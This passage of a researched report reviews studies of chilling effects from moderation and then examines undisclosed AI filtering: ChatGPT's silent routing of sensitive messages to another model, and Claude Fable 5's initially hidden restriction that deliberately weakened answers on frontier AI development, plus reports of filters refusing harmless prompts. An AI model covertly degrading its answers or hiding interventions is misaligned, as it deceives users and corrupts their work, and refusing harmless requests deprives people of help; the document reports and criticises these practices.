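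People who received more surveillance articles over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who received fewer. Only searching showed a link. The comparison was too weak to tell whether the effect wears off quickly, because chance gave most people a similar number of surveillance articles, typically between 11 and 15. For opinions, the estimated gap between someone who saw only surveillance articles and someone who saw none was 0.42 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points. That range includes both zero and the 0.17 points from the main analysis, so the two results do not conflict.

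The experiment has other limits. For opinions, it measured only how comfortable people said they would feel sharing one, not whether they did. Declining to give medical details online can also be sensible privacy protection. The researchers left out two of the 19 topics after finding that the surveillance versions had not made people feel more watched, which may have slightly inflated the average effect.

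The experiment also cannot distinguish Schauer's theory from Penney's, because an article about women deleting their apps both suggests a risk and shows readers how other people are responding to it.

The true effect of surveillance could be larger than these figures. Participants already felt watched, and the articles raised that feeling only from 3.69 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. In later focus groups with 33 of them, some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university that ran it.

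### Surveillance compared with moderation

A filter involves both surveillance and restriction, which could have different effects. Festic and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment in which the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 540 people in the United States a website feature that signalled either surveillance, through a cookie notice, or content moderation. Both features provoked negative feelings, but only surveillance led to "problematic chilling effects".

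This is some evidence that people do not fall silent merely because a site moderates content. But a general sign of moderation is much milder than having one's own request refused, and Penney's survey suggests that personal warnings have the strongest effect. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest chilling effect. The Swiss effect on sharing opinions works out at roughly 0.13 standard deviations, and a simple comparison between two groups of 270 people would miss an effect of that size about two times in three.

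Learning about surveillance does not always make people cautious. Festic and colleagues also describe an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder with 500 mostly female Austrian students. Teaching them about data collection and privacy had no significant effect on their behaviour, and students who learned facts rather than practical skills reported less of a chill over time. A provider that explains how it monitors conversations may therefore not scare its users, though a frightening news story could well affect them differently from plain facts.

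### Answers that nobody had restricted

A restriction can also affect material it does not cover. On December 20, 2021, Beijing's internet regulator told Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site, to correct its content. The site closed its comment sections the same day, hid existing comments and gave users no explanation. Users could still post answers during the week before the site restored comments.

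In *A Blessing or a Curse?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether users posted fewer answers during and after the closure. They compared 7,969 questions from the week before the closure with 7,970 questions from three months earlier. They estimated that the number of new answers fell by 2.1% during the closure and by 4% over the next three weeks. In those three weeks, answers to questions about social matters, such as news and emotions, fell by 6%, while answers to questions about subjects such as engineering and law showed no clear change.

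The answers also became longer, more concrete and more similar to answers already on the page. Zhang and colleagues infer that people were trying to avoid being misunderstood. The change resembles the tamer speech in Penney's theory, although readers gave these answers more upvotes.

The size of the fall is very uncertain because it depends heavily on which questions are used for comparison. When the researchers used questions from one month earlier instead, the estimate for the closure became about 25 times as large, and the estimate for the following weeks more than six times as large. They describe these results as consistent with the main ones, but the two sets agree only in direction. Most questions also received no answer on most days, which makes it hard to turn the model's estimates into reliable percentages.

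Fear is only one possible cause. Fewer people viewed the questions, which explains about a quarter of the fall during the closure and 8% of the fall afterwards. Some users may have stopped writing because nobody could respond to their answers, but that cannot explain why the fall continued after comments returned. Because the regulator had intervened, people may have feared the government more than the site.

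Zhang and colleagues also report that ordinary answers fell while harmful ones did not, and treat this as a sign that the closure deterred the wrong people. The evidence for this is thin. Harmful answers made up only 7% of the total, and the analysis split them into six types, such as abuse and advertising. A 4% fall in any one type would have been almost impossible to detect.

Wang, Geng and Kim, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that enforcing a computer misuse law reduced discussion on hacking forums of cybersecurity topics that the law did not target. This result is more directly relevant to security researchers.

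### More enforcement without less posting

In other cases, people kept commenting as before when enforcement increased. Maaß, Wortelker and Rott studied the NetzDG, a 2017 German law that set fines for platforms. They examined more than 33,000 posts and 7 million comments from before and after the law took effect, on ten Facebook pages run by German parties and news outlets. According to a summary by Festic and colleagues, the share of comments deleted per post rose slightly in the first two months, but neither the number of comments nor their tone showed any sign of self-censorship.

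The law penalised platforms, not commenters, so it added little to an individual's possible loss, in Schauer's terms, beyond the risk of losing a comment. The pages were large political forums, which attract people who enjoy arguing. A steady total could also hide opposite reactions in timid and defiant users.

In *The Economics of Content Moderation* (2021), the economist Jiménez-Durán came closer to randomising enforcement. In the summer of 2020 he collected 6,148 tweets, one per user. About 98% contained a slur about disability, and the rest denied the Holocaust. He reported a random half of them to Twitter as hateful. Within three weeks, Twitter removed 3.5% of the tweets he reported and 2.1% of the others.

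Users whose tweets were reported did not become less active. Their activity was 7.5% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They posted about the same share of hateful tweets as before, and were no more likely to delete posts or make their accounts private.

The experiment is weak evidence about how people react to a removal, because so few of them experienced one. Twitter generally does not tell people that someone has reported them, and the reports led to only about 43 extra removals among roughly 3,070 tweets. If all 43 authors had quit Twitter at once, average activity would have fallen by about 1.4%, well within the experiment's margin of error of around nine percentage points.

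Some authors probably received penalties that outsiders could not see, such as a temporary lock. Twitter told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by 8.8% of the reported accounts. Even if all of those people had posted somewhat less, the average would have changed very little.

The experiment also followed the people the tweets were replying to. They spent about 10% more time tweeting and liking if the tweet had been reported, and 13% more if independent raters had also judged it to be an attack. This supports Citron and Penney's argument that moderation can help the targets of abuse to speak. But the increase is surprisingly large given how rarely Twitter acted. If it came only from the 8.8% of cases with a known violation, activity in those cases must have more than doubled. The real share may be higher because Twitter did not announce every penalty, but the size of the benefit is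 still doubtful.

In a second experiment, Jiménez-Durán asked about 3,000 American Twitter users what share of hateful tweets led to a removal or suspension. The median guess was 36%. The true figure was 3.6% or 9.1%, depending on how strictly one defines hate, so the typical user overestimated it by a factor of four to ten.

In the threshold model, disclosure can correct overestimates. But these guesses were about hateful tweets, and a novelist needs to know the risk to lawful ones. Jiménez-Durán then told one group the lower figure and the other the higher one, and asked how much money they would want to give up social media for a week. Both groups wanted about $34 on average. This indicates that stricter enforcement did not make social media less valuable to them, but it does not show whether they would post more cautiously.

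### 11.8 million removals on Reddit

The largest dataset comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators often explain a removal in a public comment that names the user. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, collected 11,795,036 of these explained removals from 2021 to 2025, involving about 9.3 million users in 61,261 communities. They compared how much people posted before and after the removals.

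The study classified moderators by username. It counted accounts with "bot" or "auto" in the name as bots and those with "modteam" as shared team accounts, and presumed that the rest belonged to individuals. Bots wrote about 86% of the explanations.

Zhou and colleagues define self-censorship as a sustained drop in posting. They first calculate

*x* = ln(*N*(after) / (*N*(before) + 1)),

where *N*(before) and *N*(after) are the numbers of posts in a fixed period on either side of the removal, and the 1 stands for the removed post. They then convert *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

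*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1.443(*x* + 1.846))).

The score reaches 0.5 when posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level. The researchers chose that point because only about 5% of Reddit users in general post that much less from one month to the next.

| Posting after the removal, compared with before | Self-censorship score |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 0.03 |
| The same | 0.07 |
| Half as much | 0.16 |
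| 16% as much | 0.50 |
| 10% as much | 0.66 |

Users withdrew least after a bot removed their post. Their average withdrawal score was 0.085 lower than after a removal by a team account and 0.072 lower than after a removal by an individual. The gap was small for formatting problems and larger for harmful or illegal content.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot's decision as routine rule enforcement but a human moderator's as a personal judgement. A team account may be worst because users cannot tell who made the decision or whom they could persuade to change it. If so, automation could soften a chilling effect. Penney's theory also predicts this, since it holds that personal threats chill more.

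But bots and people mostly remove posts for different reasons. Among the explanations that the researchers could categorise, about 62% of those from bots concerned the user's account, for instance because it was too new or had too few points from other users, compared with about 19% of those from teams and 17% from individuals. A newcomer whose post is removed because their account is a few days too new has a good reason to return, and the removal is not a criticism of what they wrote. Harmful or illegal content accounted for 0.6% of the bots' explanations and about 7% of the teams'.

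The bots' advantage appeared within every category of offence, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. But within a category, bots may handle the clearest cases and leave the contentious ones to people. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause.

It is also unclear whether the removals reduced posting at all, since the study compares moderated users only with one another. Posting on Reddit fluctuates a lot anyway. If monthly changes among users in general follow a bell curve with the spread that Zhou and colleagues report, ordinary fluctuation alone would produce an average score of about 0.12. The average was 0.081 after removals for formatting, which is below this rough benchmark, and 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content, which is only slightly above it.

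The study's main limitation for understanding AI filters is that every user in the dataset received a public explanation. It therefore can't show how people react when a system blocks or hides their work without notice or explanation.

### Why posting less need not be self-censorship

Users may post less after moderation for reasons other than fear. They may find the answer to a removed question elsewhere, or get annoyed with the moderators and write just as freely on another forum. Spammers may stop because the removals worked as intended, and users with locked accounts cannot post.

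The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the novelist posts a chapter every week, a moderator removes one for gore, and she then cuts every battle from the rest of the book but keeps to her schedule. Her score on the Reddit measure stays at about 0.07. Zhou and colleagues calculate compliance as

(1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance),

where resistance means an unusually high rate of further removals. The novelist has no further removals, so she counts as highly compliant, although she has given up scenes that the rules allowed.

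Researchers have to look at what people write as well as how much. The Zhihu study did this by measuring the length and similarity of answers, but cautious writers and well-informed ones can both produce long answers that resemble earlier ones. A clearer sign of self-censorship would be a fall in permitted posts close to what the rules prohibit, while other posts held steady. Even then, writers might have moved the missing posts to another site.

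### Where the results agree and where they clash

Together, the studies support the idea that people become more cautious when they feel watched or personally threatened. The Swiss experiment is the strongest evidence because it randomised exposure and used a representative sample, but its effects were small. Penney's survey and the Twitter copyright study suggest much stronger reactions to legal notices, but the survey relies on respondents' predictions and the Twitter study lacks a comparison group.

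In the two Twitter studies, posting fell after copyright notices but not after reports of hateful tweets. Much of this difference may come from the studies' designs. Every account in the copyright study had received a notice, whereas most tweet authors in the reporting experiment never learned that anything had happened. Even a strong reaction among the few who were penalised would not have shown up in the average.

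The studies of moderation are harder to reconcile. A sign of moderation did not chill people in Stoycheff's experiment, yet answers on Zhihu apparently fell when the site restricted only comments. Zhihu's users experienced a real, unexplained closure after a government demand, while Stoycheff's participants saw a feature on a web page. Any of these differences could matter, and no study here tests them separately.

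None of these experiments randomly varied how much writers or researchers knew about a chatbot's filter. A provider could do this by giving writers the same chatbot and filter, but showing the rules and the reasons for refusals only to a randomly chosen group. It would have to collect the finished stories, including passages written without the chatbot, so that scenes the writers wrote themselves are not counted as lost.

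Such an experiment would have to be large. If the difference between the groups were as small as the Swiss effect on sharing opinions, each group would need about 930 writers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Switching the same writers between the two versions, as the Swiss researchers did with their articles, would require fewer people, but writers who had seen the rules in one session would remember them in the next.

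## Cases in which users were not told about a filter

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something stopped the request. AI companies have sometimes passed a request to another model, or weakened the answer, without telling the user. The reply then looks normal, so the user has no particular reason to suspect a filter. Users found the known cases by chance, or companies described them in their own documents, so there may be others.

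### ChatGPT's change of model in mid-conversation

Paying ChatGPT users could choose which OpenAI model answered them, but in September 2025 OpenAI began testing a safety router that could override that choice for individual messages. If a conversation touched on something sensitive, the router could send the next message to a different model without notifying the user.

OpenAI had published the general idea on September 2 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would soon send "some sensitive conversations", such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a request before answering. It said reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests. It did not mention whether users would see the switch.

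Users discovered the router in technical data that accompanied ChatGPT's answers. On September 27, someone posted on X that the data showed prompts going to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. The next day, a pseudonymous author, Lex, examined 48 exchanges. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) reports that harmless remarks could trigger the router. The request "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot) went to the safety model.

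The data are good evidence that switches happened, and OpenAI soon confirmed that it was testing such a system. They are much weaker evidence of what caused the switches. The exchanges came from one user's tests, and OpenAI's router used the conversation as well as the latest message, so something said earlier may have mattered more than the compliment. Lex concludes that any emotional prompt sets off the router, but 48 exchanges are not enough to establish that.

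Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on September 28 in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reposted. Turley wrote that the router acted on "sensitive and emotional topics", that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". Lex accused OpenAI of stretching a policy that covered only acute distress. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had given acute distress only as an example. But the published rule was vague, and users could not have predicted from it that a cheerful remark might change the model.

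Telling users about a switch only when they ask is a poor substitute for a notice, because users who don't suspect a switch won't think to ask. Since the router chose a model for each message separately, the model that answered the question might also not be the one that wrote the previous reply.

Nield found in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off. One user complained that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported signs of a second hidden model, apparently for prompts that might ask for something illegal.

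A novelist could easily have run into this router. If the prose suddenly went flat while she was writing a widow's farewell to her husband, she might have blamed her prompt, the model or her own idea. There is little evidence of how often fiction triggered a switch. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user complained that an imaginary scenario about company politics had triggered one, and that the replacement model would not discuss the scenario.

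### What ChatGPT users learn now

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025. OpenAI said this faster model now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. It did not change the notice to users, repeating that ChatGPT would tell them which model was active when asked.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that on December 11, ChatGPT also stopped switching to the reasoning model automatically for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper paid plan. The news site Storyboard18 (2025) interpreted this as the removal of a safeguard for sensitive conversations. But OpenAI had already moved most of those conversations to the Instant model in October, so the December change probably affected them less than that interpretation suggests. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one of the models the complaining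 users had wanted to keep.

In its model notes from October 2025 to May 2026, OpenAI did not announce a switch to automatic notices for sensitive conversations. The notes also leave unclear whether it still routes these conversations for people on the more expensive plans. Its last clear commitment therefore dates from October 2025 and leaves it to users to ask.

OpenAI has since described another approach in a post about context in sensitive conversations. The company says ChatGPT can now detect subtle signs of risk that build up over time and respond more carefully, for example by refusing harmful details or suggesting something safer. If a model only becomes more cautious, there is no switch to announce. A user may notice a refusal but would struggle to recognise a gentler answer as a safety measure.

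ChatGPT does notify users in some other areas. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains what to do when a notice appears and how to report a mistaken block. A biologist whose answer about viruses is delayed may therefore learn more about what happened than a novelist whose scene of grief is softened.

OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, seems to have had the same problem in February 2026. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber wrote that the tool became slower and felt "very different" one afternoon, and that they found the name of an older model in the logs. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes what appears to be a company statement about users rerouted by cybersecurity checks. The statement included a promise to add notifications, which implies that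 the rerouting started without them. Both sources are forum posts, and the subscriber only guessed that the cybersecurity checks were the cause.

### The hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its announcement described filters in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Flagged requests would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. The announcement did not mention a fourth restriction, which worked differently.

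Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page document about the abilities and risks of Fable 5, disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. It stated that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model.

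The restriction covered work such as building systems for a model's initial training, spreading that training across many computers, and designing AI chips. Anthropic listed three methods it might use: modifying the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction with steering vectors, or making small trained adjustments to the model.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other companies that might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so it presented the restriction partly as a way to enforce an existing rule. In the revised system card, Anthropic admits it is uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development are.

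Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This could still be a large share of some customers' work. If the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the filter would have weakened the answers to about 30% of their requests, and if they produced 1%, about 3%. Customers could not check the estimate because they had no way to count the weakened answers.

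In this case Anthropic published the rule but concealed from users when their answers were affected. An engineer who read the passage would know that Anthropic weakened some answers, but not whether it had weakened hers. In September 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's models began refusing Wikipedia's "History of abortion" article. The company had not announced a change, but anyone who tried the article could see the refusal.

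Weakened answers are also hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" in the model. The launched version may have worked better, but an engineer who got a bad answer would still have had to guess whether the model had made a mistake or been restricted.

### The reversal

Nobody seems to have discovered the restriction by using Fable 5. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage in the system card. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers, developers and policy experts were objecting within hours of the launch.

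Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. Telling users about the filter would partly address Lambert's objection but not Howard's.

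Anthropic backed down almost immediately and apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced a fuller statement from its developer account, in which the company said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8 every time and that developers using its API would receive a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed this but thought dropping the restriction entirely would be much better.

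Anthropic changed the system card on June 11. The changelog at the front lists each edit, including a new description of the safeguard and the removal of a footnote about models running the earlier version. It records that the safeguard's behaviour changed and links to a post by the developer account, but does not mention that Anthropic had originally meant to hide the safeguard from users. Readers who want to know what the first version contained need a copy like Willison's.

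The restriction remains. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists "a narrow set" of frontier development tasks among the filtered subjects. Users now see the same notice and label for these tasks as they do for biology, and can report a mistake.

To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that this filter blocks before Claude has written anything. A developer whose request is wrongly flagged may therefore have to pay for a refusal. With the hidden version of the filter, she would have paid for a bad answer without knowing it was bad.

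Reports that Google secretly tightened the filters in its Gemini app in August 2026 are unconfirmed. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an unsigned article, relies mainly on users' posts and a fall in the app's ratings. It gives two dates for one of its main sources, August 9 and September 9, and the second is a day after the article's own date. If the reports are right, Google didn't tell users that the rules had changed, but many of them could see that their requests had been refused.

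### The argument for secrecy

Anthropic defended its first approach by arguing that people can probe a visible safeguard. Each notice shows them that the filter has caught something, so the filter has to withstand repeated attempts to get past it, and making it that robust takes time. A hidden filter reveals less, so Anthropic said it could target the filter more narrowly and release the model sooner, with "very few false positives".

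This argument is reasonable. If secrecy let Anthropic use a narrower filter than its first one for biology, fewer honest users would run into it. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, a spokesperson did warn that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

The advantage may have been short-lived, however. By September 2026, Anthropic said the visible filter on frontier development was among its filters with the lowest false-positive rates. It gives no figures, so the visible filter may still make more mistakes than the hidden one did. But if Anthropic could make a visible filter fairly precise within three months, hiding the earlier one mainly saved it time.

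The argument is also based only on the number of mistakes, not on the harm each one does. Suppose that a hidden filter wrongly flags 100 requests and a visible one wrongly flags 1,000 (invented figures). Each user who sees a notice loses five minutes taking the request elsewhere, or about 83 hours in total. Each user who gets no notice spends two hours trying to fix a deliberately weak answer, or 200 hours in total. The hidden filter wastes more than twice as much time despite making a tenth as many mistakes. With these numbers, it would be the better choice only if each of its mistakes wasted less than 50 minutes.

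That calculation leaves out the harm a filter prevents. If secrecy stopped a catastrophe that a visible filter would miss, that would far outweigh a few hundred wasted hours. But Anthropic used visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, where it feared bioweapons and large-scale attacks, and hid only the restriction on AI development. If visible filters were acceptable for biology and cybersecurity, it is hard to see why the one on AI development had to be secret. One possible reason is that a broad filter on AI development would have caught many ordinary programmers.

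### What users lose

Anthropic asks people to report wrongly blocked requests because these reports help it narrow its filters. Users cannot report the mistakes of a filter hidden from them, so the claim of very few false positives would have depended almost entirely on the company's own testing.

Users who are not told about a filter also do not know when to try another tool, even if a good one is available. Data Science Dojo summarises an objection from alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss papers, that a refusal shows users where the limit is and a fallback to another model lets them compare the two models, but a silently weakened answer does neither.

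The damage to research could spread beyond the person using the model. Suppose a scientist asks Fable 5 to write code for two ways of training a language model, and the filter weakens its help with only one of them. That method might then perform worse in the experiment because of its code. If she published the result, it would mislead people who had never used Claude. With a visible fallback, she could repeat the test using one model throughout, or at least report the problem.

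Users whom the filter never affects also have reason to doubt their answers. Anthropic expected 99.97% of traffic to be unaffected, but a researcher working near the restricted subjects could not confirm that her own traffic was unaffected, so she would have to check good answers as suspiciously as bad ones.

A company can notify users that a filter acted without explaining how it works. Anthropic, for example, gives developers only the category of a blocked request. Any notice still gives an attacker some information, because it confirms that the filter acted, so some conflict between security and disclosure remains.

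The security argument fits ChatGPT's router poorly, because a person in distress is not usually testing a filter for weaknesses. Turley's statement did not include it. OpenAI could have stayed quiet out of kindness, since telling people they seem distressed might upset or embarrass them. A label naming the model that produced each answer would avoid that problem.

### Hidden filters and self-censorship

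A filter cannot make people censor themselves if nobody knows it exists. Before users found ChatGPT's router, it could spoil a novelist's farewell scene without deterring her from writing one. A secret filter can therefore obstruct writing without having a chilling effect, and in that narrow sense it deters people less than a visible one.

That changes once people learn that hidden filters exist. A novelist who has read about the router may take every flat paragraph as a sign that she has touched on a sensitive subject, and start avoiding grief, affection or illness to keep the model she chose. Penney's theory makes this plausible, since users are uncertain and feel that something is assessing what they write. Schauer's theory predicts a weaker reaction, because the only penalty for a switch of model is a worse answer.

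These cases do not show that users gave up subjects after learning of a hidden filter. The ChatGPT users who complained were angry about losing control of a product they had paid for, and the researchers who criticised Anthropic were loudly defiant. Neither group described giving up a subject. People who did so quietly would be hard to find, and no study has compared users' requests before and after they learned of such a filter.

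The Fable 5 episode may also have taught companies the wrong lesson, that it is safer to publish nothing about a restriction unless a law or contract requires it. Anthropic faced the outcry because it had disclosed the restriction, however obscurely. If it had left the passage out of the system card, users might have taken months to notice the weaker answers, or never noticed them.

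## Laws that require platforms to give reasons

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation adopted in 2022, requires companies that host users' posts to explain most of the restrictions they place on those posts. For example, if a social network hid a novelist's picture of a bayonet fight for breaking its rules, it would have to tell her that it had hidden the picture and why. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's provider must also give her an explanation if the chatbot refuses to write the scene.

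### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA text published by the Council of the EU imposes more duties on services that do more with users' content. Intermediary services transmit or store information that users provide. Hosting services are intermediary services that store it at the user's request, and online platforms are hosting services that also make it available to the public.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
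|---|---|---|
| 14 | Intermediary services | Publish clear terms on restrictions |
| 17 | Hosting services | Send the affected user a statement of reasons |
| 20 | Online platforms | Handle complaints free of charge |
| 21 | Online platforms | Engage with outside dispute settlement |
| 24(5) | Online platforms | Send statements of reasons to a public database |

Small companies are exempt from the last three duties unless they run a very large platform.

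Article 14 requires a provider's terms to describe its restrictions on the content users provide and how it moderates that content, including its use of algorithms and human review. The terms must be in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language", and the provider must tell users about significant changes to them. It must also apply its restrictions proportionately, with regard to freedom of expression. But Article 14 does not expressly require providers to publish a classifier's threshold or error rate.

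Article 17 covers removing or demoting content, stopping payments, suspending all or part of the service, and suspending or closing an account. It therefore prohibits most shadowbans. In a case brought by a user of X, a Dutch court ruled that the article also covers hiding an account from search suggestions (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*).

### What a valid statement contains

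The table applies Article 17's requirements to an invented case, in which a platform has hidden the novelist's picture from search.

| Required information | What the platform might write |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | Hidden from search across the EU for 30 days |
| The facts, including whether someone reported the content | Our own check found a close-up of an open wound |
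| Any use of automation | Software detected the picture and made the decision |
| The rule, and why the content breaks it | Section 4 bans graphic injury, and the wound fills most of the picture |
| How to contest the decision | Complain to us, use a certified dispute body or go to court |

If the platform considers the picture illegal, it must name the law and explain why the picture breaks it. The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible and allow the user to contest the decision effectively. A message saying only that a post "violated our guidelines" would not meet these requirements, because it gives no particular rule and no facts.

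The exceptions are narrow. A host need not send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material, such as spam. Article 17 also does not apply when an authority orders the host to act against illegal content, but Article 9 then requires the host to inform the user.

The DSA has no general exception for notices that would help people evade a filter. X argued in the Dutch case that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate, but the judge found no basis for that argument in the DSA. Leerssen accepts that explanations could in theory help spammers and criminals, but considers this a remote concern while platforms explain too little. A host covered by Article 17 would therefore struggle to justify a hidden restriction with the defense Anthropic first gave for its filter on AI development.

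The largest gap concerns ranking. Article 17 applies only when a host acts against content because it is illegal or breaks the host's terms. If a platform shows the novelist's picture to fewer people because it predicts they will not click, it owes her no statement of reasons. To her, this looks the same as an unlawful shadowban. She can test whether her account appears in search, but Leerssen points out that subtler demotions in recommendations are much harder to prove.

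### Complaints and outside review

Platforms must give users at least six months to complain about a restriction. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, so software cannot make them alone. If a complaint shows that the content broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must promptly reverse its decision.

A user can also take the dispute to any independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The low cost could encourage people to contest mistakes, since respondents to Penney's survey most often gave cost as their reason for not challenging a mistaken legal notice.

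The body's decision does not bind the platform, though. A novelist could win after three months and still have to go to court to get her hidden picture restored. Even if the platform complied, the decision might come too late for a picture meant to promote a new book.

### What audits of the public database found

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened the database of statements in September 2023. It includes details such as the rule the platform cited and the type of restriction, but not the content itself, so researchers can check whether platforms report consistently but not whether a particular removal was correct.

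Early studies found vague and inconsistent entries. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements made by eight large social networks between March and October 2024 and concluded that these problems had persisted for a year.

The Commission then standardised the separate reports in which platforms summarise their moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first standardised reports with 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. The table shows how often each platform said it had enforced its own terms without being prompted by a user's report.

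| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
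| X | none | 20.9 million |

Trujillo and colleagues expected the two columns to match in principle. Some of the gap may be lawful, because platforms do not have to send statements about spam but do count its removal in their reports. This could explain part of the difference at Snapchat or YouTube, but it is much less likely to explain the difference at X, which recorded no such actions.

X's other entries were also implausible. Almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements concerned "synthetic media", and X claimed to have handled nearly every case without automation on the day the user posted the content. The DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but X's median delay was 31 days. TikTok's was 18 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat had almost none.

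The platform sends its explanation to the user separately from its database entry, so a user may have received an explanation even if the entry is missing, or an unclear one even if the entry is complete. The audits are therefore good evidence that regulators lack reliable data, but only indirect evidence of what users learn.

The database also provides little information about how much lawful speech platforms remove. When content breaks both the law and their terms, LinkedIn and Pinterest record it as a breach of their terms. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) recommends requiring platforms to specify whether they acted under a law or their own rules, and replacing vague categories such as "scope of platform service" with clearer ones.

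The standardised reports do contain figures on the accuracy of automated moderation, including precision, the share of flagged items that really broke a rule. The platforms reported precision from 86% for users' content on YouTube to 99.8% on X, compared with only 9% in the invented chatbot example near the start. If the platforms' figures are right, their filters make far fewer mistakes per flag than a filter looking for very rare offences. But each platform calculates its own figures, and a platform that counts every uncontested removal as correct will appear very precise.

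### Enforcement so far

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the rules on reporting illegal content and contesting decisions. *EU says Facebook and Instagram violate the Digital Services Act* (Çelebi, 2025) describes "confusing" obstacles for users. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the appeal forms did not appear to let users give explanations or evidence. The novelist could not have used such a form to explain that her picture illustrated a war novel.

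The company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes its ruling. The wider case against Meta, which owns both networks, continued into July 2026, when the Commission issued another preliminary finding, about addictive design on Instagram. PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach addictive design* (2026) reports fines under the DSA of €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the shopping site Temu in May 2026. The fine on X concerned its verification badges, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its missing statements of reasons.

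### Whether the duties cover chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first generative AI service to face the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. About 159 million people in the EU used its search function each month, above the 45 million threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for approved researchers.

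Whether Article 17 applies depends on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service, which the designation does not settle. The DSA classes search engines as intermediaries but does not specify whether they are also hosts. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and has left open the status of its ordinary chat function. Kaamel, a compliance company, noted soon after the designation that the Commission had not yet published the full decision.

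In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' prompts so that they can return to old conversations. Users can also upload files and instructions to build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and publish them for others. They consider custom GPTs the clearest case of hosting, and argue that the public ones also make ChatGPT an online platform.

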